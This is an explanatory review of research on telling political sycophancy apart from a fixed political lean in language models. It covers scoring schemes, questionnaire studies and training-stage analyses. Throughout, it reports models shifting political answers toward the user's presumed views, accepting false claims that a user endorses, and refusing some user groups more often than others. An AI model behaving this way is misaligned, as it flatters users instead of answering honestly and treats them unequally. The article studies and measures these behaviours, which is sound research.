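# Political Sycophancy and Fixed Political Bias in Language Models: How to Tell Them Apart

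## What is the difference between a model that leans and a model that follows its user?

People ask large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about political matters such as taxes, abortion, immigration and whom to vote for. Since early 2023, researchers have been checking whether the answers favour one side. A model may give a slanted answer because it leans in one direction whoever is asking, or because it shifts its answer toward the politics of the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. When a progressive gets a progressive answer, neither that person nor a researcher who sees only that exchange can tell which of these happened.

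Suppose three people ask the same model, in the same words, whether the government should raise the minimum wage. One says she is a progressive, one says he is a conservative, and one says nothing about politics. If all three get the same moderately left-wing reply, the model leans left and does not follow its users. If the progressive gets a case for the increase and the conservative gets a case against it, the model follows its users, and those two replies alone do not show what it would say to someone who hadn't mentioned politics.

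The *baseline lean* of a model is the political position it expresses when it has no information about the user. *Political sycophancy* is a shift in its political answers toward the views the user has stated or presumably holds. Each has to be measured separately. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Framing the Narrative*, examining where a model stands and then how its stance changes through interaction. They point out that two models with similar baselines could behave quite differently in use.

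### Three scores and what follows from them

Suppose that raters score every reply from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used this scale, with a panel of three language models as the raters. Write s(L) for the score of the reply to the left-leaning user and s(R) for the reply to the right-leaning one. Write s(0) for the reply to the *default prompt*, meaning the question with no information about who is asking. Then:

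- lean = s(0)
- span = s(R) − s(L)
- midpoint = (s(L) + s(R)) / 2
- asymmetry = s(R) + s(L) − 2s(0)

A span of zero means that both users got the same answer. A positive span means that the answers moved toward the users' views, and a negative span means that they moved away. The asymmetry is twice the gap between the midpoint and the lean, which equals [s(R) − s(0)] − [s(0) − s(L)]. This is how far the conservative user moved the model to the right, minus how far the progressive user moved it to the left.

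Here are three invented models.

| Invented model | s(L) | s(0) (lean) | s(R) | Span | Midpoint | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| B | −5 | −4 | +3 | 8 | −1 | 6 |
| C | −7 | 0 | +7 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

A and B both score −4 under a default prompt, so a questionnaire would show both as left-leaning. But B gives conservative users right-wing answers, while A never does. C has a lean of zero, so it would look neutral on the same questionnaire, even though it follows its users further than A or B does and gives neutral answers only to people who don't reveal their politics. Because C's midpoint is also zero, this behavior shows up only in its span, not in an average over users.

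B's asymmetry of 6 comes from a conservative moving it 7 points and a progressive moving it 1. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found a similar asymmetry in six real models, which moved about eight times as far for a conservative Republican as for a progressive Democrat. Such an asymmetry can have more than one cause. A model that already gives the left-wing option on most questions has little room to move further left, and Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a default prompt may itself imply a particular kind of asker.

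Spans are only comparable on the same scale. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used five-point survey answers, so the largest possible gap was 4, and they took the answers given with no user biography as s(0). The gap between answers to users described as liberal and those described as conservative ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. All such figures are averages over many questions, so a model that is left-wing on climate and right-wing on guns can have an average lean of zero without being sycophantic.

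### Changing the user instead of counting mistakes

On factual questions, sycophancy produces errors that can be counted. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Nearly all the models rejected the sums when the user offered no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user, introduced as a mathematics professor, said they were correct. Answers about the minimum wage can't be scored this way, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about what the government owes whom. Siding with the user on such a question is therefore not in itself an error.

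A researcher can test for sycophancy by holding the question fixed and changing the user's position. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) argue in *SWAY* that calling a model sycophantic is a causal claim, that the same model would have answered the same content differently if the user had taken the other side. Their test adds a nudge for or against a position to an otherwise identical prompt. The score, which requires no answer key, is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the share of "yes" answers under a nudge toward yes and the share under a nudge toward no. A model that says yes 80% of the time under the first nudge and 8% under the second scores 1, and a model that ignores the nudge scores 0. On 500 contested debate questions, the averages for six models ran from −0.06 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which moved slightly against the nudge, to 0.66 for Gemma 3 4B, which corresponds to saying yes about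 four and a half times as often when nudged toward yes as when nudged toward no.

Bhalla and Gligorić also distinguish pressure from evidence. It is sensible for a model to revise its answer after a good new argument, but a user sounding certain gives it no reason to. So a test of sycophancy has to keep new arguments out of the prompt, or at least keep them the same for both sides.

A fixed lean can also raise measures of agreement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) defines "perspective sycophancy" as excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint, and has participants rate how closely explanations of ten political topics reflect their own views. Model A would earn high ratings from progressives without adjusting its answers to them. The rating is evidence of sycophancy only when it is compared with a rating of what the model writes knowing nothing about that participant,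 or when the sample balances left and right so that a fixed lean cancels out.

### Identity cues, opinion cues and role instructions

A user can reveal their politics through an *identity cue* or an *opinion cue*. An identity cue is information about who the user is, such as "I am a conservative", with no argument or opinion on the question asked. An opinion cue is a view on the question itself, such as "I think raising the minimum wage kills jobs." A model can follow an opinion cue by repeating the user's view, but to follow an identity cue it has to infer what people in that group usually think about the minimum wage and then shift its answer toward that view.

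Fu and colleagues found that models that yielded more to a user's political identity tended to yield less to the user's stated opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76 across 13 models). They wrote 450 policy dilemmas, attached a neutral news item to each, and gave the models a description of the user's political group, a first-person narrative arguing for one side, both of these, or neither. Kimi K2.5 had a span of 15.8 for identity and −5.2 for opinion, meaning it followed the label and moved against the argument. Llama 3.3 70B had spans of 4.6 and 10.3. Kimi K2.5 would therefore have seemed fairly robust in a test that used only stated opinions. When the two cues conflicted, the label sometimes had the stronger effect. For a user described as a committed conservative who argued a left-wing position, Kimi K2.5 moved 6.9 points to the right. The model judges agreed with each other less in these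 mixed cases, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain. But the model followed the views the user presumably held over those the user had expressed, which shows why the definition of sycophancy has to include presumed views.

A *role instruction*, such as "You are a Democrat", tells the model to answer as someone else. A model that complies is doing what it was asked, and its reply doesn't show its lean because it isn't the model's default answer. Nor is the reply sycophantic, because the instruction doesn't reveal the user's own politics. A Republican preparing for a debate might want exactly that answer. This capacity is usually called steerability, and recent studies that assign political personas, including *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) and *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), analyse it under that name. Fu and colleagues also assigned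 personas to five of their models. The persona changed a model's political position, but it explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's cue then moved the model. In the notation above, a role instruction shifts all three scores together and leaves the span roughly unchanged.

The boundary is less clear in practice than in the definitions. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) gave six commercial models statements from a German voting-advice website. The prompts introduced leading members of parliament with either "I am" or "You are". The researchers expected the "I am" prompts to shift the models' answers only partly and the "You are" prompts to replace the models' positions. They saw no notable difference between the two, and suggested that "personalization" might describe the result better than sycophancy. The models may also have treated a description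 of the user as an instruction. Wei and colleagues had raised that possibility a year earlier, suggesting that the examples that teach a model to follow instructions may not teach it to distinguish a user's instructions from a user's opinions.

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that instruction-following cannot fully explain the shift, because the models with the strongest left lean moved furthest right for a conservative user (a correlation of 0.80 across six models), whereas a model committed to its position should resist. But role-play could produce the same pattern, which weakens this evidence. A model that simply played a conservative would end up in about the same place wherever it started, so it would move further the further left it began. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some instruction-following is almost certainly involved. The difference between sycophancy and role-play may matter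 little to a conservative user, who gets a conservative answer either way. It matters to a developer who wants to remove sycophancy but keep role-play, because the model must learn to distinguish a conservative user's question from a request to answer as a conservative.

### Why a refusal is not a centrist answer

Many replies to political questions take no position. The model declines to answer or sets out both sides without choosing one, and both count here as a *refusal*. A refusal such as "I don't take sides on this" should not be scored at zero, the middle of the scale, because that would treat it as a moderate position like "the minimum wage should rise modestly", which people on both sides can dispute.

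*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) shows that the shortcut can give three different systems the same average score of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10: one that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone the same balanced answer, and one that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear. Batzner and colleagues took the shortcut when they recorded refusals as "Neutral". Their scoring rule, borrowed from the German website, gives half a point whenever one side is neutral and the other agrees or disagrees. A model that refused every question would therefore score as 50% aligned with any party that took a firm stand on everything, from the far left to the far right.

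Refusals distort the scores more when they depend on the user. If a model answers progressives at −6 and refuses conservatives, scoring the refusal as 0 produces a span of 6, as if the conservative had received a moderate answer. Dropping the refusal leaves no span to compute. Either way, the result doesn't show that only the progressive got an answer. Timoneda found real cases of this, so researchers need to report refusal rates for each kind of user alongside the scores.

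### How training could produce either pattern

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions; it may respond to one question by writing another. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example prompts paired with good replies. Next, *preference training* rewards replies that human raters, or models used in their place, prefer. In the common version, raters compare several replies to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly.

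Pretraining could produce a lean through the content of the documents. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset. Pretraining could also produce sycophancy. A web page that opens with someone describing himself as a conservative tends to continue with conservative opinions, and a model that predicts text well will learn that pattern even if no one rewards it for agreement.

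Preference training can also produce either a lean or sycophancy. The model acquires a lean if the raters, or the guidelines they work from, favour one side's answers whoever is asking, and it becomes sycophantic if the raters favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the better predictors of which reply a person chose, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

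For some years this made preference training the usual suspected cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. On questions of opinion in politics, philosophy and language research, where agreeing with the user half the time would be neutral, the base models already agreed 71 to 72% of the time and the finished models 92 to 94%. The preference stage added nothing in one model, 2 percentage points in another and 7 in the third. On factual questions, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every base model tested gave weight to a claim placed in the prompt, but the tendency to drop an answer because the user objected appeared mainly after the later training. Preference training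 may still have influenced the earlier stages indirectly. Yang and colleagues note that many of the example replies used for fine-tuning came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training.

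## How was a fixed political lean measured, and where does it come from?

Researchers first looked for political slant in chatbots by using questionnaires written for people. They put the questions to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, and scored its replies as they would score a person's. They told it nothing about who was asking, so they were measuring s(0) in the notation above.

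### The first questionnaires

The most common instrument was the Political Compass test, a website with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". The respondent picks strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position between −10 and 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used the test and listed the complaints against it: unclear scoring, vague statements, a bias toward libertarian results and a focus on Western debates.

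One answer to such complaints is to use many tests. Rozado (2023), in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, 14 in English and one in Spanish. *POW* (2025) counts 14 of the 15 results as left of centre.

Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte (2023) gave ChatGPT 630 statements from the Political Compass and two voting advice applications, the German Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer, which match voters to parties by their views on policy. On the German statements, ChatGPT agreed most with the Greens, closely followed by the Social Democrats and the Left Party, according to Hartmann's university, TUM (2023). The Dutch results were similar. They also gave ChatGPT five reworded versions of the Political Compass, once each. It stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant every time, but scored much closer to the centre when the statements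 were negated. A respondent with settled views should get the same score after negation, so some of the original score probably came from a tendency to agree with any statement.

A year later, Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, extended the work to 24 chat models from many companies. He ran 11 tests ten times on each model, for 2,640 runs, and put randomly chosen neutral wording around every question. On the Political Compass, the models averaged left (−3.69 on the economic axis) and libertarian (−4.19 on the social axis). Nearly all the other tests gave similar results. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of the models as centrists, and Rozado had no explanation for this. Scores were similar across repeat runs, with a standard deviation typically about 8% of the average.

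### ChatGPT compared with a role-played Democrat

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, used the Political Compass statements without relying on where the test puts its centre. They compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with the answers it gave when playing a partisan:

1. They asked ChatGPT for its answers to the 62 statements with no role at all.
2. They asked again with a role instruction to answer as an average Democrat, then as an average Republican, then as a radical version of each.
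3. They repeated every round 100 times with the statements in random order, because the same role often produced "disagree" in one round and "agree" in the next.
4. They coded the answers from 0 to 3, averaged them for each statement, and correlated the 62 default averages with the 62 averages for each role.

The default answers correlated at 0.96 with those of the role-played average Democrat. The correlation was −0.12 with the average Republican, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.86 with the radical Republican. It was 0.98 with role-played Labour supporters in Britain and 0.97 with role-played Lula supporters in Brazil. In a check using 62 politically neutral questions, the default answers closely matched those of both parties' role-players, so the party labels alone did not produce the gap.

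This design measures lean against the model's own idea of a Democrat or a Republican, which may be inaccurate. When Motoki and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer as a member of the military, a group that leans Republican in the United States, its answers were still closer to those it gave as a Democrat than to those it gave as a Republican. Correlation also ignores how strong the answers are, so a model that merely agrees wherever the Democrat strongly agrees, and merely disagrees wherever the Democrat strongly disagrees, can still correlate perfectly with the Democrat.

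The design also does not test tailoring, because a role instruction does not reveal the user's own politics. The experiment measures s(0) and some role-played reference points, but not s(L) or s(R). The hypothetical models A and B would get the same correlations if they played the roles the same way.

### What changes when the model may answer freely

These studies needed an answer to every statement, but chatbots often decline to give one. In Rozado's tests, GPT-4 gave no usable answer on 33% of attempts, mostly because it responded that it had no political preferences. When that happened, he asked again, up to ten times. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) objected to this method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They argued that a side taken only under pressure is weak evidence about the model, and that people seldom ask chatbots survey questions anyway.

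"Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?" found 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice. It also tested ten models with prompts that listed the four options but didn't tell the model to pick one. Three of the four GPT models never chose an option, and the fourth did so once. Mistral 7B, the most compliant model, chose an option for about three-quarters of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model could not hold opinions and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Most of these are refusals by the definition used here, and a forced-choice test makes the model state a position instead.

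Small changes in wording also shifted the measured lean. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for their opinions in ten near-identical ways. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state your opinion". The largest gap between two wordings exceeded the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

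In the last experiment, they asked both models to write something a user might want, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the statement, but still told them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in free writing, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model went from disagreement to agreement on any statement. This one-way pattern looks like the habit of agreeing that Hartmann's negated statements had already suggested. Among the changed answers that counted on the economic axis, about two-thirds moved from left to right, while most changes on the social axis went in the libertarian direction.

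So a model's exact Political Compass coordinate is not stable, but the direction of its lean held up better. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten multiple-choice wordings, and Rozado replied that the direction is consistent across retests, models and questionnaires. The questionnaires support the modest claim that chat models side with the left more often than with the right when pressed to choose. Later studies of ordinary text give that claim some independent support. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) summarises a 2025 follow-up by Röttger and colleagues, who asked models to write texts about debated issues and found them much closer to US Democrats than to Republicans. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mostly liberal lean in conversations about politics, as judged by a panel of three models.

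### Where the lean comes from

If a lean came from the documents used in pretraining, base models should already show it. Rozado gave his 11 tests to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and they scored close to the centre. That could mean chat training creates the lean, but choosing answers at random produced nearly the same scores, so a central score could reflect either coherent moderate views or random answers. The base models also gave no usable answer 42% of the time. When a program sorted their replies into the allowed options, its choice matched Rozado's own reading in only 56% of a sample, compared with 93% for chat models. He called the result inconclusive and noted that pretraining might instil a lean that shows only once a model has learned to answer questions.

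*Navigating the digital spectrum* adds a reason for caution about any score near zero. The study shuffled the order of the answer options, so a model that chose by position rather than content would end up at the centre. The larger chat models leaned left-libertarian under this procedure. Models that landed near the centre had probably hardly responded to the political content.

Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by changing the training text. They first placed 14 models on the Political Compass. For older models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word, they compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and words like "disagree" in the sentence "I ___ with this statement". Models that write text replied freely ten times, and a separate program judged whether each reply agreed. The models fell in all four quadrants. BERT and its relatives were more authoritarian than the GPT models,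 which may be because more of their training text came from books rather than web pages.

They then continued pretraining two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of about equal size: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts with the same three leanings. Left-leaning text generally moved a model left or in a liberal direction, and right-leaning text moved it the other way. The largest reported shift was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. For example, news moved RoBERTa by about 0.6 points on each axis on average. More text and more passes through it did not push the model to the extremes.

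To test whether this mattered outside a questionnaire, Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa and four of its partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same examples for each. The version given extra training on left-leaning news scored 89.9% on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0% for the version given extra training on right-leaning Reddit posts. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning version scored slightly lower, at 86.2% compared with 86.9%. Left-leaning versions were also better at detecting misinformation from right-leaning outlets and worse at detecting it from left-leaning ones, while right-leaning versions showed the opposite pattern. The gaps in hate speech detection were only a point or two, but the extra text caused them, because the models differed in nothing else.

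Feng's result is the clearest causal evidence that training text can shift a model's political lean, though RoBERTa and GPT-2 are small models that were not trained to chat. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, by Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, found that further training changed models' scores, but that politically rich text did not change them differently from neutral text. A changed score alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has absorbed the politics of its training text. Feng's evidence is stronger because texts with opposing politics generally moved scores in opposite directions, but the many small shifts deserve less weight than the large one. In 2026 researchers returned to the question by retraining models on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI.

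Later training can also shift a model's political lean. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 34,000 passages of left-leaning text, and separately on about 32,000 passages of right-leaning text. Both sets included replies he had generated with the slant he wanted. Each model shifted in the intended direction. An earlier right-wing version had cost only $300 in computing, according to the Manhattan Institute's *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems*.

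A company could do this on purpose, but that doesn't show that any did. Rozado suggested that raters' instructions, or the cultural norms around them, might produce an unintended lean. He also considered whether other developers' models had picked up ChatGPT's lean by training on its output, but doubted that this could account for all 24 models.

In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) directly compared models before and after chat training. To avoid incoherent replies, they checked which of the allowed answers the model assigned the highest probability. They had the necessary access to only two models, both from Meta's Llama 3 family.

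| Score | 8B, base | 8B, chat | 70B, base | 70B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, economic (negative = left) | −0.62 | −0.99 | −0.49 | −4.24 |
| Political Compass, social (negative = libertarian) | −4.62 | −1.33 | −4.31 | −2.72 |
| SapplyValues, cultural (positive = progressive) | 0.00 | 2.19 | −3.12 | 2.81 |

After chat training, the larger model moved well to the left on economic questions, while the smaller one barely moved. Both became less libertarian on the Political Compass but more progressive on a second questionnaire, SapplyValues. The base models were already far from the centre on the social axis, either because they had a lean or because they favoured certain answer labels regardless of the statement. Chat training clearly changed the scores, but we can't tell from two models in one family how much of the lean in commercial chatbots comes from it and how much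 comes from the left-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues found in training data.

### The lean in newer models

Sakhawat and colleagues also gave the Political Compass, SapplyValues and a third questionnaire, 8Values, to 26 chat models available in late 2025, ten times each. On the Political Compass, 96.3% landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. When they tested seven models with ten wordings from Röttger's work, differences between the models accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores and the wording for less than 2%. This is compatible with what Röttger found, because these percentages depend on how far apart the seven models are, and a total over dozens of statements can stay steady while individual answers flip. The quadrant's name may mislead, because across the models the Political Compass social score barely correlated with SapplyValues' measure of attitudes to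 authority (0.03) but correlated strongly with its measure of cultural progressivism (0.72).

Not every model clearly leans left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used 20 multi-turn role-play scenarios, seven of eight models did. The exception, xAI's Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but its scores varied so much that the average was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports a similar mix, with Grok giving conservative answers on security and liberal ones on social justice, which partly cancelled out.

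Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether the political lean models show on questionnaires carries over to real political decisions. He gave 66 models the 75 questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models clustered left of the parliamentary average. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in German, leaving eight models.

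On the Smartvote questionnaire, those eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party, but on the referenda they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referenda, although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is caution about change. Left-wing parties more often recommend voting for new measures, so a model that rejects proposals once their drawbacks are clear will disagree with the left without having moved right. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referenda and Mistral's model on 40, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But the other six models didn't vote yes detectably more or less often than no, and they also shifted toward the centre. The contrast between abstract principles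 and concrete policy is also imperfect, since one Smartvote question proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

Another possible explanation is that the models remember referendum results from their training. GPT-5.4 matched the public's verdict on 97.9% of the referenda. Barmettler argues that remembering the results would not determine which party a model agrees with, but it could if centrist parties tend to be on the winning side. He found no significant drop in agreement with the public on referenda held after a model's release, but this check used only eight referenda for each of the two models he reports in detail.

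In contrast to the Swiss result, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that models took centre-left positions in all three countries it covered. It compared the models with parties on matters that had come before each country's parliament. In Spain, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and very little with the conservative PP or the far-right Vox. Asking models about real decisions therefore does not reliably remove the lean, and the Swiss result may be partly due to the use of referenda or to something specific to Switzerland.

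The left lean on questionnaires has nonetheless persisted into newer models. Törnberg and Schimmel reproduced it in six of them before changing anything about the user. Five other studies did not vary who was asking. Hartmann and colleagues varied the wording, Motoki and colleagues varied the role the model played, Feng and colleagues varied the training text, and Röttger and colleagues varied how freely the model could answer. Barmettler varied the language and the kind of political question.

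## How far do a model's political answers move with the user?

Early experiments varied the user by adding a few lines about them to a multiple-choice question. By 2026, researchers were running whole conversations and recording whether the model answered each user and what answer it gave.

### The first biographies

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave Anthropic's models questions from a political typology quiz. A short biography before each question revealed the user's politics, and the researchers counted how often the model picked the answer that such a user would favour. Larger models did so more often, up to the largest tested, which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to Wei and colleagues, who reused the questions a year later, preference training did not reduce this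 matching and sometimes increased it.

Wei and colleagues found the same trend in Google's PaLM models. Increasing model size from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised how often answers matched the user's views by 19.8%, and increasing it to 540 billion raised the rate by a further 10%. Training the smallest model to follow instructions raised it by 26%. A fixed lean could not explain these results, because the models did not prefer the matching answers when the prompt left out the user's views. But in preliminary tests, ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy, so this early evidence came from research models rather than the chatbots people were using.

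According to *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Perez and colleagues also found that preference training could make a model's stated political views more extreme. The same training could therefore strengthen both a model's political lean and its sycophancy.

Sharma and colleagues found that human raters tend to prefer replies that match the user's beliefs, which is a possible reason for the sycophancy. Later work suggests this preference is weaker and less uniform. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings, including the one Sharma used. In that collection, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In a collection with raters from five countries, the gap was only 1.5 percentage points. On contested moral claims, the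 category closest to politics, the gap ranged from 3.3 to 19.6 points depending on the collection. Raters' preference for agreement evidently depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

### "I am" and "You are"

Batzner and colleagues published their most detailed results for ChatGPT-3.5, with users claiming to lead one of six German parliamentary groups. When the user gave no biography, the model's answers scored 63.5% agreement with the Greens. Agreement rose to 73.0% when the user claimed to lead the Greens and fell to 46.3% when the user claimed to lead the far-right AfD. The answers leaned toward the Greens and also changed with who the user claimed to be.

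Agreement with the leader's own party rose by an average of 8.9 points across the six leaders after "I am" and 8.6 points after "You are". The shift was incomplete in both cases. Answers to the supposed AfD leader still agreed more with the conservative CDU-CSU and the liberal FDP (about 63% each) than with the AfD (54.6%). This may be partly because models had trouble stating party positions accurately, as the version of the study published in 2025 found.

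In that version, Batzner and colleagues attributed the changes to steerability rather than sycophancy. They had argued earlier that such a test can't measure a model's intent or how a user perceives its answers. That is a good reason not to infer flattery, but political sycophancy as defined here requires only a shift toward the user's views, and the "I am" prompts produced one. But because the averages were similar, we can't tell from the size of a shift whether the model was accommodating a politician or playing one. The names of real politicians may have encouraged role-play, so experiments with ordinary, invented users are more informative.

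### When a user gives both a label and an opinion

Fu and colleagues tested identity cues and opinion cues separately and together. All 13 models moved toward the politics suggested by the user's identity label. Most also moved toward an opinion the user stated, although Qwen3 32B barely did (a span of 1.1 on the 20-point scale) and Kimi K2.5 moved away from it. Models that were more susceptible to one kind of cue tended to be less susceptible to the other, but with only 13 models, their exact ranking is uncertain.

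When the user gave both a label and an opinion, the models' answers shifted by less than the sum of the shifts each cue caused alone. The average shift with both cues, ignoring direction, was between 3.8 and 7.1 points depending on the model, whereas the two separate shifts would have added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. The shift with both cues was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts. A model that has already shifted in response to a label therefore usually shifts little more when the user also states an opinion.

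A more extreme label did not always move a model further. Six models shifted less for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", the group furthest to the right, than for "Committed Conservatives". Some of their replies to Faith and Flag Conservatives described the group instead of adopting its point of view. A study that used only the most extreme label could therefore underestimate a model's span.

The judges also recorded how the replies favoured one side. With no cue, 18% of replies ignored the trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one. This rose to 30% with a label and 38% with an opinion. The share that left out one side's facts was 9% with no cue, 20% with a label and 28% with an opinion. Replies shaped by a label thus looked more balanced than those shaped by an opinion, which would make the shift harder for a user to notice.

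Two features of the design may have made the models respond more strongly to labels. The instructions told the model it was "providing an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", which a model could reasonably treat as a request to tailor the analysis. The label also appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, while the opinion appeared in the user's message. When Fu and colleagues swapped these positions for two models, both effects remained significant. The scores are also approximate, because the model judges' ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.63) on 100 replies to users who gave both cues.

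### Which parts of a biography matter

In their biography experiment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues created 2,700 user profiles that varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. They asked models questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia, and had them choose from five survey answers so that no model was needed to judge the responses. All eight models in this analysis moved toward liberal positions for liberal users and conservative positions for conservative users.

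The resulting gaps of 0.61 to 1.48 points came almost entirely from stated ideology. It explained 10% to 37% of the variation in a model's answers that the other factors did not explain, while no other personal attribute explained more than 2%. So the models' answers shifted towards the politics users stated, but changed little with race or education, which might have hinted at those politics.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from the comparison because it gave too few usable answers, responding usably to only 59% of the biography prompts. It failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones, and the gaps don't include this difference in treatment.

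Users can also signal their politics through vocabulary. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the same policy questions with different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Across ten models, the choice of terms moved answers by an average of 0.74 points toward the side that uses them. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models (those anyone can download) and 4.2% for closed ones. But these terms carry assumptions, so the models may have been responding to what the question implied rather than to the person asking.

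### Abortion: what the model says and whom it answers

Timoneda made refusals part of the experiment. It consisted of 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, covering abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. Each conversation about abortion followed the same script:

1. The user mentions an upcoming election and states a view over several messages. The view ranges from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, with an undecided user in the middle.
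2. The user asks, "So should abortion be legal?"
3. The user presses twice for a direct answer without hinting at which answer would be welcome.
4. The user asks the system to guess their politics on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 10 (liberal).

In a comparison group, the conversation opened with the question. Timoneda ran 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and type of user.

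These users stated opinions about abortion but never named a party, so the experiment used opinion cues. But the systems also inferred the users' general politics. When DeepSeek gave a guess, it placed strong conservatives at 0.08 on average and strong liberals at 9.93. So an opinion can also work as an identity cue in ordinary conversation, and the two influences that Fu and colleagues separated probably act together.

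GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each reply took a position and scored those that did from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Higher scores are more liberal, the reverse of the left-to-right scale used earlier.

| System | Refusals, all users | Score with no user information | Lowest and highest average score among user groups | Strong liberals answered | Strong conservatives answered |
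|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 6.79 | 4.82 and 8.40 | 90% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | none | 0.09 and 8.21 | 26% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | none | 6.65 and 8.35 | 31% | 9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 5.00 (2% answered) | 0.07 and 4.05 | 24% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | none | too few answers to compare | 5% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none | none | 0% | 0% |

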